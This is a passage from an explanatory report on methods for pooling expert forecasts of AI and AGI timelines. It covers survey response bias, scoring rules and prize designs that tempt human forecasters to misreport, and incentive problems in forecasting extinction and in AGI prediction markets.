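| Chloe | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, twice the median of the three people's own probabilities. But if Ben and Chloe swap their answers in the middle column, both methods give 40%. Multiplying gives the correct median when the panelists rank in the same order on both questions. People who think AGI is likely this century probably also tend to expect it sooner, so 40% by 2050 may be close to the LEAP panel's actual median. Checking this would require the individual answers.

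Taking the median of the conditional dates also gives Chloe's date as much weight as Ana's, even though Chloe thinks AGI will probably not arrive this century.

### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

Different ways of combining forecasts can give very different results, even when everyone answers the same question in the same way. Suppose forecaster A has quartiles of 2028, 2030 and 2034, and forecaster B has quartiles of 2045, 2060 and 2085. One way to combine them is to average the dates at which they reach each probability. A reaches 25% in 2028 and B in 2045, so the combined forecast reaches 25% at the midpoint, 2036.5.

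The other way is to pick a year and average the two probabilities. A's probability by 2034 is 75% and B's can't be below zero, so the average is at least 37.5%. That is much higher than the probability the date average gives for a point more than two years later.

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Forecaster B | 2045 | 2060 | 2085 |
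| Average of the dates | 2036.5 | 2045 | 2059.5 |
| Average of the probabilities | 2028–2030 | 2034–2045 | 2060–2085 |

(The last row gives ranges because three points don't fix the rest of each curve.)

Averaging dates produces a forecast midway between A's and B's, which makes sense if both are making noisy guesses at the same thing. Averaging probabilities produces the forecast of someone who thinks either A or B is right but can't tell which. This forecast gives weight to both an arrival around 2030 and a wait of half a century, so its curve is wider at both ends. For a government deciding whether to have a law ready by 2034, averaging probabilities seems safer, because it still gives weight to A's early dates instead of settling on a compromise date that neither forecaster believes in.

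Averaging dates also gives misleading results when anyone names a very distant one. In the 2023 survey, the average estimate of the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years, according to Adamczewski's table, while the median was 70 years. A few enormous answers had raised the average, and an answer of "never" would have made it impossible to calculate. AI Impacts avoids this problem by averaging probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

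### What each way of pooling hides

Taking the median gives the same result whether you pool dates or probabilities. If half the forecasters have reached 50% by 2050, then 2050 is the median of their dates and 50% is the median of their probabilities for that year. Extreme answers also have little effect, since the median of 70 years would be the same if the longest answers were 500 years or a million.

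Medians and averages can mislead when forecasters fall into two camps. Suppose that 51 of 101 forecasters give an event a 5% chance and the other 50 give it 95%. The median is 5%. If one person switches from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the average moves only from 49.6% to 50.4%. Neither figure shows that nobody is near the middle. Adamczewski found a similar split in the 2023 survey's forecasts of full automation of labor. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of researchers was near 0% and another was near 100%. He found no such split over high-level machine intelligence.

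Medians also obscure the views of minorities who expect something to happen soon. On every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median probability was below the average in the early years and above it later. The median curve is therefore narrower, giving less weight to both early arrival and long delay. He uses the median in his own headline figures, but rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". The median was also lower when researchers in the 2024 survey estimated the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI. Portfolio reports an average of 18.3% and a median of 10%.

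Some forecasters prefer to average odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With n people, the geometric mean of odds is

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

In Adamczewski's example, two people give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the more sceptical person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 1.0%. That drop is sensible if the person has good grounds for saying one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred, but if the person is just overconfident, it makes the pooled forecast overconfident too.

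With the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% can pull the whole group's forecast to zero. Many of AI Impacts' respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski had to replace extreme answers with milder ones before using the method. The result then depended heavily on where he set the limits. When he raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary average of probabilities. The ordinary average therefore treats a 1% forecast much like a 10% forecast, which discards a lot of information in a survey that asks people about the 10% and 90% points.

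Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to some power greater than one. With a power of two, 70% becomes about 84%. The argument for it is that people often know different things. If one forecaster says 70% because of progress in software and another says 70% because of falling chip prices, someone who knew both facts should be more confident than either. But if the two have read the same article, their agreement adds no evidence, and extremizing makes the forecast overconfident.

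Raising the odds to a power above one would also narrow the spread of a timeline forecast. A power of two turns 25% into 10% and 75% into 90%. Applied to LEAP's conditional forecast, it would leave the median at 2050 but cut the chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to 10%. For short-range questions, an intermediary can test different powers against past results and keep the best one, but nobody has enough resolved questions about the arrival of AGI to do the same.

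On platforms where people can revise their forecasts at any time, many forecasts are old. Recency weighting gives newer ones more influence. Suppose 80 people answered a year ago with dates around 2035, and 20 answered this week with dates around 2030. With equal weights, the median stays near 2035. If each new answer counts five times as much as an old one, the new answers outweigh the old by 100 to 80, and the median moves to about 2030. This is an improvement if the recent forecasters are responding to real news, but they may just be the kind of people who visit the site after a dramatic product launch. Someone who reconsidered and still expects 2035 looks the same as someone who forgot about the question, unless they resubmit their forecast. A sudden shift in the median can therefore mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered.

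Medians have a purely arithmetical problem when a question has several possible answers. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 10%, and the three medians add up to 30%. For this reason Murphy and colleagues switch to averages when LEAP panelists divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. (A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, argues that FRI misreported that question for another reason.)

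### How wide the pooled curve should be

A survey can estimate the average opinion precisely even when its respondents disagree widely. In the published plots of the AI Impacts results, the shaded band around the average curve was a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. Grace and colleagues warn that the band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because they had more respondents, not because opinions had converged. Adamczewski says that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. His own version shows the middle half of respondents instead. Their probabilities for the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048 range from 1% to 60%.

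A typical expert's range also leaves out the disagreement between experts, which makes up about half of the total variation in LEAP. Suppose one expert expects an event in 2040 and another expects it in 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each expert's variance is 10² = 100. Their central dates are each 10 years from the average of 2050, which adds another 100. The pooled variance is 200, half of it from disagreement, and the pooled standard deviation is about 14 years.

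If FRI calculated the AGI quartiles of 2039 and 2065 as it did the percentiles in the LEAP paper, they are the medians of the experts' own quartiles. They then reflect a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement among experts. If the even split between these two sources applies to AGI, the range between the pooled quartiles would be about 1.4 times as wide, roughly 37 years instead of 26. That width is a rough guess, because the split is an average over many other questions from LEAP's first three surveys, but anyone who reads the published quartiles as the panel's full uncertainty will think the panel is surer than it is.

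### Who answers

No pooling method can include the views of people who never gave a forecast. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is unrealistic, or engineers who are busy trying to build it, have little reason to forecast when it will arrive. There is no list of invited participants, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues to take its survey, and 15% did. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the questionnaire, and that they would have answered differently from those who did.

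A larger sample does not correct for nonresponse bias. If the 10% of researchers who reply give an event a 50% chance on average, and the other 90% would have given it 40%, the true average is 41%. Sending ten times as many invitations would still produce an estimate of 50%, with a narrower confidence interval.

Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answers the objection in a methodology post, Grace's *FAQ*. She explains that AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 each and sends many reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views on risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Surveys of similar size do no better. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results implied about 10% for mailings as large as this one.

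Grace's best evidence against self-selection is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of very advanced AI before gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample, 5%. Enthusiasm for the subject can't have drawn these respondents in, so it is unlikely that the result came from worried researchers answering the survey in disproportionate numbers. This evidence is less useful for timelines, because people can avoid a survey for reasons unrelated to risk.

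Some known gaps in the samples would make the published dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. The 2024 survey probably also underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, according to its authors, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

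According to Portfolio's figures, AI Impacts analysed only 1,580 of the 2,052 replies to the 2024 round, after removing the 23% that came from people it had invited by mistake. Grace's post criticises a rival survey for, among other things, apparently excluding 20% of completed questionnaires. Removing people who should not have been invited is reasonable, but such a high error rate suggests that the invitation list was unreliable.

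For LEAP, FRI instead recruits prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, including highly cited scientists, well-known economists and technical staff at AI companies. This makes the panel a fair guide to what a minister would hear from well-known advisers, though prominent people are not necessarily skilled forecasters. The mix of professions doesn't seem to matter much. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant.

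### How much pooling helps

For all these problems, a pooled forecast is usually better than one person's. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose two people give 40% and 80% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. The average of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16. In general,

Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts.

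An average forecast can't score worse than the forecasters do on average, and it improves on their average score most when they disagree. It can still score worse than the best forecaster, who scored 0.04 here, but nobody knew beforehand who that would be. A median forecast can score worse than the forecasters do on average, though it often gives a similar improvement.

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, so its forecasts could be tested against real outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 84th percentile. Choosing the right kind of expert would have helped far less, because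 only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate.

Individual participants had failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The pooled forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule, although FRI calls the evidence weak, and they still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. Pooling cancels errors that differ from person to person, but most participants underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks, and taking the median could not correct this shared error.

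## How scores and prizes shape what forecasters report

On most platforms, people forecast for points, rankings or money, and some will enter a probability they don't believe if it would earn them more. Pooling uses these forecasts as reported. Proper scoring rules should prevent such misreporting, because they give an honest report the best expected score.

Metaculus uses a die to show how a scoring rule that looks sensible can reward people for misreporting what they believe. Under this rule, your score is the probability you gave to whatever happened. If you say a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six, which is the true chance, you average 0.72. If you say 5%, you average 0.80, because five out of six rolls aren't sixes and you get a higher score on each of those.

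The Brier score doesn't have this problem. If someone believes an event has probability p and reports r, their expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

A lower score is better, and the report r appears only in the squared term, which is smallest when r = p. The other term, p(1 − p), comes from the event's uncertainty, and the forecaster can't change it.

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score on each question. Platforms also average scores over time, add them up across questions and give prizes to the leaders, and each of these practices can give forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe.

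### Questions that close early

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that several sites, including Good Judgment's public website, GJ Open, used scoring rules that were not proper. GJ Open gave forecasters a Brier score for each day and averaged the scores over the days the question was open. The average is not proper, even though each daily score is, because the number of days the question stays open depends on the outcome.

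In their main example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks. Otherwise it stays open for a year and resolves no. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0% for the rest of the year. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole life of the question and the score is (1 − r)². If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52, so even a terrible forecast hardly matters. The expected score is

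0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest when r is about 74%. An honest forecaster who says 10% expects a score of 0.081, while one who says 74% expects 0.026. In general, if t is the true probability and i is the early period's share of the full period, the best report is

t / (t + (1 − t)i).

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, and can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 88%.

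Many questions about AI have a similar shape. If a question asks whether a company will announce some system by the end of the year, a "yes" can come at any time and closes the question at once, but a "no" has to wait for the deadline. The chance is usually spread over the whole period, though, which makes the distortion smaller than in the 74% example. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an announcement at the end of each quarter, or 20% over the year:

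| Quarter | Honest forecast, if it hasn't happened yet | Best report under the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 34% |
| Second | 16% | 21% |
| Third | 11% | 13% |
| Fourth | 6% | 6% |

This improves the forecaster's expected score only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.148. But anyone who looks up the forecast in the first quarter sees 34% when the forecaster believes 20%. Sempere and Lawsen also found a small gain, about 6% of the score, from mildly exaggerating forecasts of an event that could happen on any of several days.

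They give one case that fits the pattern, a GJ Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before 23 April 2021. The crowd's initial probability looked too high, given how long he had already been in power. They don't think anyone did this deliberately. The crowd may simply have misjudged Thai politics, so this one question is weak evidence.

Scoring rules can avoid rewarding inflated early forecasts by fixing the weight of each day in advance. Metaculus averages scores up to the scheduled closing date even when a question resolves early, and counts the remaining days as zero. Its help page gives the example of a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, forecasters could raise their scores by predicting almost 100% at first, when only a "yes" could resolve the question, and lowering their forecasts later. The disadvantage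 is that someone who correctly predicts an early event gets a small score. New users complained about this so often that Metaculus added an explanation to the page.

GJ Open seems to have kept the faulty rule. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, the site subtracts the crowd's average daily Brier score from the forecaster's and multiplies the difference by the share of "possible days" on which the forecaster had an active forecast. Questions about whether something will happen "before" or "by" a date generally close once it happens. The site doesn't define "possible days", but if they end when the question closes, early forecasts still count for too much. Subtracting doesn't help, because a forecaster can't control the crowd's score.

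Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem with IARPA during the tournament in which the original superforecasters qualified, but that other participants voted against changing the rule. The private platform that superforecasters now use has a proper scoring rule. Still, the flawed rule helped decide who qualified as a superforecaster, and the same tournament produced much of the evidence for extremizing pooled forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that the effect on those findings was small. In their examples, a forecaster could gain 10 to 20% by exploiting the rule, whereas Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters beat the other research teams by 35 to 72%.

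### Prizes for the top few

A proper score also stops encouraging honesty when only the top scorers win a prize. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question whose true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob gets the best score if the event happens, and Charlie does if it doesn't. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she cannot win with her honest forecast. If she says 0% or 100%, she wins half the time.

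Sempere and Lawsen simulated the same problem in a tournament with five numerical questions, a field of 30 and prizes for the top three. They added a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind every question. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much better than the roughly 10% expected by luck. Distorting their forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Each result comes from about 5,000 simulated tournaments, which is enough to show that distortion beats honesty here, but not to be sure that distorting two questions beats distorting one.

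Honest forecasters did worse in another simulation, which had ten yes-or-no questions and prizes for the top five. The best performers were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly won prizes less often than any other group, including the unskilled.

People do this in real contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He built one model of the games and another of his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

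Metaculus has made its tournaments less winner-take-all. Before March 2024, its prize formula contained an exponential, and according to Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*, one user sometimes won more than 90% of the money. Metaculus now adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, which measure how much better their log scores are than everyone else's, and divides the money in proportion to the square of that sum. Anyone with a negative sum gets nothing.

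Making prizes proportional to the square of a forecaster's score still rewards risk. Suppose a cautious forecaster is certain to finish with 100 points, while a reckless one has an equal chance of finishing with 0 or 180. The reckless forecaster averages only 90 points, but their squared score averages 16,200, compared with 10,000 for the cautious one. In a large field, the reckless forecaster can therefore expect to win about 60% more money.

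Metaculus says its method is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The expected square of a total score is the square of its average plus its variance. With ten times as many independent questions, the squared average grows a hundredfold but the variance only tenfold, so luck matters less. *The Metaculus Cup series is live* describes a schedule of about four new questions a week for four months, or nearly 70 in all, on varied news topics.

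A tournament about AI is less likely to meet this condition. If AI progresses faster than people expect, 20 questions about 20 benchmarks may mostly resolve the same way. Someone who exaggerates all 20 forecasts in one direction is then close to making one large bet. Metaculus can give less weight to questions it thinks are highly correlated, which helps, but somebody has to judge the correlations before the questions resolve.

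### Easy questions and copied forecasts

When platforms rank people by their average Brier score, forecasters do better by avoiding hard questions. Even someone who knows the true probability p expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a 40% event and 0.05 for a 5% event. Suppose a forecaster has an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this person should answer only questions whose probability is below 20% or above 80%, because any question in between can be expected to worsen their average. Many of the AI questions that policymakers most want answered are in that middle range.

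Comparing each forecaster with the crowd mostly removes the incentive to choose easy questions, because a hard question is hard for everyone. GJ Open ranks people by the sum of these comparisons and gives zero for a skipped question, and Metaculus tournaments work similarly. But GJ Open also shows each forecaster's plain average Brier score in large type near the top of their profile, so people who care about that number still have the incentive.

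Scoring forecasters against the crowd creates a different problem if the platform averages their relative scores instead of adding them. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5% and one forecaster is certain it won't happen. Correcting the crowd would raise their relative score by a few thousandths at most, while Sempere and Lawsen say that good forecasters typically beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question. Answering would therefore lower a good forecaster's average, which gives them a reason to skip the question and leave the crowd's 5% uncorrected.

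Adding up scores removes that problem but rewards copying the crowd. The pooled forecast is better than most people's own, so copying it usually earns a better score than not answering. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, who was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question. They also found that at least one person in the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast.

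Metaculus has since retired the points system behind those rankings, but forecasters can still benefit from copying the community forecast. It has a positive Peer score on average, so a copy should too. Metaculus also keeps a leaderboard that adds up people's scores against chance across many questions. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* acknowledges that this leaderboard recognises people who forecast a lot.

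To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the community's median forecast at the start of many tournament questions. Metaculus says a bot that answers 50% until it can see the median will "score quite poorly". Hiding the median works best on questions that are open only briefly. When a question about the arrival of AGI stays open for years, almost everyone who joins can see the median before they answer.

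Copied forecasts make the median slower to respond to news, though they don't make it wrong. People who copy on hundreds of questions rarely update their answers, so those old answers hold the median in place when better-informed forecasters change theirs. Copied forecasts also make a crowd look larger than it is. If 60 of the 100 people who answered a question about AI copied what they saw, only 40 contributed any information.

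GJ Open rewards copying less, because it compares each forecaster's score with the median score of everyone who has an active forecast. On a yes-or-no question, someone who enters the median forecast scores about zero, the same as someone who skips the question. However, the site displays the average of the newest 40% of forecasts. If these reflect recent news, someone who copies that average will tend to beat the median, which includes older forecasts.

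### Keeping information private

Contestants who explain why they changed a forecast help their rivals catch up. Sempere and Lawsen describe a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, where few people forecast in the first round. The organisers then required each participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds. One top-ten forecaster said they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with money at stake, because they had realised that sharing didn't benefit them.

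Nine of the ten leading Metaculus forecasters at the time had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered, and three of them on less than 6%. Secrecy is one possible explanation, but writing comments also takes time, whether or not there is a prize. Most forecasts on GJ Open also came without comments, but users there can see each other's probabilities. If someone with a good record suddenly enters 100%, other users can guess that this person knows something.

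For AI timelines, the absence of forecasters' reasons may be a bigger loss than any distortion in their numbers. A forecast of 2032 is more useful to a reader who knows whether the forecaster is counting on faster chips or on a test they expect AI to pass soon. Readers can also notice when an argument is out of date, which they can't do with a bare number.

Competitors might also spread false information. In 2017, Delphi Analytica published a supposed poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who studied the case thought the main motive was mischief and the second was profit. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider this an urgent problem for forecasting platforms, which were small at the time, but expected it to get worse if prizes grew.

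Platforms can reward people for sharing their reasoning. Metaculus sometimes gives prizes for comments, and its $58,000 tournament for automated forecasters in early 2026 required bots to submit reasoning with each forecast. GJ Open says that becoming a superforecaster takes good comments and collegiality as well as accuracy.

Sempere and Lawsen also suggest paying each forecaster partly for the accuracy of the group's pooled forecast, so that helping a rival raises everyone's pay. This works only if the score directly determines the payment, because when a fixed prize is divided according to the scores, one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Funders would therefore have to agree to a contest without knowing what it will cost, which few are likely to want.

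### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking its winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do just as well as honest ones.

Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. For one question with n forecasters, each person's chance of winning is

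1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. One minus the Brier score works. A forecaster can't change anyone else's score, so the only way to improve their chance is to improve their own expected score, and with a proper rule that means telling the truth.

In the example with Alice, Bob and Charlie, if Alice reports honestly, she now has a 38.7% chance of winning whatever happens, and the other two average 30.7% each. If she claims to be certain, her chance falls to 30.3%.

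The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. With n entrants, the formula gives each at most a 2/n chance of winning on any question, so among 100 people even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. Anyone who enters a reasonable guess has about a 1% chance, so forecasters have little incentive to spend weeks on research.

For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. With 100 forecasters, the original proof required on the order of a million questions to reliably choose someone close to the best. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the method actually needs fewer questions, by a factor of roughly the number of forecasters, but that is still tens of thousands. By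 comparison, the 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions. If everyone reported honestly, choosing someone close to the best of 100 forecasters by picking the highest score would take about 1,500 questions at most.

Separate lotteries for each question also encourage honesty only if forecasters believe the questions are independent, which is doubtful for a set of questions about AI. A contest can avoid this problem by holding one lottery on a randomly chosen question, but then the best of 100 forecasters is back to a 2% chance of winning.

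Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise that also picks the winner at random. It uses a technique from machine learning to make each person's odds of winning change smoothly with their forecasts, so that no small change can decide the contest. Forecasters may still gain by reporting something slightly different from what they believe, but going beyond a small margin is always a mistake. In exchange, the method needs only about as many questions as an honest contest would.

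Metaculus could not easily adopt the lottery, because the formula only works for scores with a fixed maximum and minimum. Metaculus prefers log scores for their sensitivity to extreme probabilities, and log scores have no minimum. Its limits on forecasts, 0.1% and 99.9%, give its scores a lower bound in practice, but a lottery would still have to spread its odds over a range from about −900 to +100 on yes-or-no questions. Raising a forecast from 70% to 80% on an event that happens gains 20 points, which would hardly change anyone's chance of winning.

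A simpler fix for the early-closing problem is to count each forecast once. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranked entrants on the forecasts they had standing on January 17 and divided $10,000 accordingly. Under this rule, it makes no difference when a question resolves, but entrants have no financial reason to update for the rest of the year.

### How many people take advantage

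The best defence of existing platforms is that most forecasters don't distort their forecasts to win. Sempere and Lawsen say that Metaculus and GJ Open have healthy communities that disapprove of people who improve their rank at others' expense. Most users also aren't competing for much money. The distortion shrinks as a contest gets longer. In the simulations with 30 rivals, the benefit of distorting one forecast was much smaller after about ten questions.

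However, a longer contest doesn't always solve the problem. Sempere and Lawsen also simulated 100 forecasters answering 30 questions, with prizes for the top five. The forecaster who knew the true distributions won a prize about 10% of the time. Skilled forecasters who made a few of their distributions too narrow to stand out won about 15% of the time, and so did some unskilled forecasters whose guesses were scattered around the truth.

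A bad scoring rule can distort forecasts even if no one is trying to cheat. People who happen to exaggerate will rise in the rankings, and others will study their scores and learn to exaggerate too. If the platform then hires its top-ranked forecasters, or gives their forecasts extra weight, it passes the exaggeration on to its clients.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which exaggerated forecasts have a more accurate simple average than honest ones, for the same reason that extremizing can help. But an intermediary can extremize honest forecasts itself, and methods that do this have consistently beaten simple averages in practice. It can't easily correct exaggerated forecasts when it doesn't know who exaggerated or by how much.

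At least one leading forecaster has explained how scoring affected him. In 2021, CSET-Foretell, a site that used the same kind of score as GJ Open, asked whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. A forecaster in the top 1% commented that he would get a lot of points if the government sued. He added that a "no" would only come years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score.

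## Rewarding forecasts of distant and catastrophic events

A forecaster who doesn't care about a score due in four years has even less reason to care about one due in 2100, and if humans go extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Officials and funders still badly want forecasts of such events, so researchers have looked for ways to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome.

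### When nobody is left to collect

Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction by 2100 has probability p, reports r, and earns 1 minus their Brier score. If humanity survives, they earn 1 − r². If it doesn't, they earn nothing, whatever they reported. The expected reward is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − r²),

which is highest when r = 0, for any p below 100%. Someone who is 90% sure of extinction and someone who gives it one chance in a thousand both do best by reporting 0%. The log score has the same defect. The penalty for a low forecast falls due only if the event happens, and by then nobody is left to pay it.

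Disasters that leave survivors distort forecasts less. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and has a chance q of being able to collect the reward after it happens, the best report is pq / (pq + 1 − p). For a catastrophe with a 10% probability and an even chance of collecting afterward, the best report is about 5%.

Forecasters don't follow these incentives closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the XPT, the median superforecaster gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and the median expert gave it 6%, although a forecast of zero would have maximised any eventual score. But forecasters who ignore the reward when they choose a number also have little financial reason to research it.

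For AGI, late payment can push forecasts up instead. Suppose a platform pays as soon as a question about AGI by 2100 resolves, and a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by then, around 2035 if at all. At 4% interest, a dollar in 2035 is worth about 70 cents today and a dollar in 2100 about 5 cents. The forecaster maximizes their expected reward by reporting 93%, because a correct "yes" pays out 65 years sooner than a correct "no". The platform could remove this distortion by paying everyone in 2100, but those payments would be worth little today.

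### The cost of waiting in a market

Prediction market prices can stay wrong when contracts take years to settle, even if informed traders know they are wrong. Suppose a "yes" share costs 5 cents, the true chance is 1%, and the contract settles in four years. An informed trader can buy "no" for 95 cents and has a 99% chance of collecting $1. The expected return is 0.99/0.95 − 1 = 4.2% over four years, or about 1% a year. A safe deposit at 4% a year would turn the same 95 cents into $1.11. The trader therefore has no financial reason to correct the price, and the market keeps showing a probability five times too high. "Yes" would have to cost more than 15 cents for a bet against it to have a higher expected return than the deposit.

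Some markets have responded by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and positions to US users whose average monthly balance is at least $250. With that interest, the trader in the example above would earn about 4.5% a year, slightly more than from the deposit. When Kalshi introduced the scheme, at 4.05%, it told customers they no longer had to choose between earning interest elsewhere and making a trade. Interactive Brokers was paying 3.13% on some of its event contracts in July 2026.

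Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected events. The 13 events on its list in March 2026 covered American elections, the fate of five national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none were about AI.

Kalshi's main AGI contract pays out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page that lists the contract for users of a cryptocurrency wallet, showed prices of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. By June the before-2030 price had reached 46%, and Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* listed a total volume of about $810,000.

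If Kalshi paid no interest, a price of 46 cents would be a poor guide to what traders believe. Someone who could earn 4% elsewhere until the end of 2029 would buy "yes" only if they put the chance above about 53%, buy "no" only if they put it below about 38%, and otherwise stay out. Kalshi pays eligible users 3.50%, which narrows that range to between 45% and 47%, ignoring fees and the possibility of an early announcement.

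Few people trade on AGI even when the wait for a payout is short, so waiting is not the only reason. In June 2026, Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027 had only half a year left, so traders would have lost little interest on the money they tied up. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page that tracks the trades, showed a volume of $78,000 from 504 traders. The same page listed $3.15 million on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of that month. The previous year's version of the AGI contract had a higher volume, $358,000 from 1,000 traders, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* mentions nearly $10 million in bets on the latest OpenAI model. Traders may prefer questions about product launches, or they may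 not want to bet on what a company chooses to call AGI.

### Paying the pessimist first

Interest doesn't reward a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning "yes" share. A bet can avoid this problem if the sceptic pays the pessimist first. The pessimist can spend the money now, and repays a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity has survived.

Suppose Oscar lends Paula $100 for ten years, and Paula puts the chance of extinction in that time at 10%. In a bank at 4% interest, the $100 would grow to $148. Paula sees a 90% chance that she will have to repay Oscar, so she can promise him up to $148/0.9 = $164 without expecting to lose money. Oscar thinks extinction is out of the question, so any repayment above $148 looks like a profit to him, and they can agree on a sum between $148 and $164.

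Oscar has made Paula a ten-year unsecured loan. If he sees a 10% chance that she will go bankrupt, die or refuse to pay, he needs $164 back just to break even, which leaves no terms that both would accept. Paula could put the money in escrow as a guarantee, but then she couldn't spend it before the end of the world, which was her reason for taking it.

These bets also can't distinguish between the low probabilities over which most forecasters disagree. If Paula gave extinction a 50% chance, she could promise up to $296, and a promise that large could show that she really expected disaster soon. At 5% she could promise $156 and at 1% about $150, and ordinary differences in credit would hide that gap of about $6.

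### Asking about the next two years

Intermediaries can also reward forecasters for accuracy on short-range questions and use the results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with more weight given to forecasters who do well. Such tournaments score forecasters against real events and pay them soon enough for the reward to matter to them.

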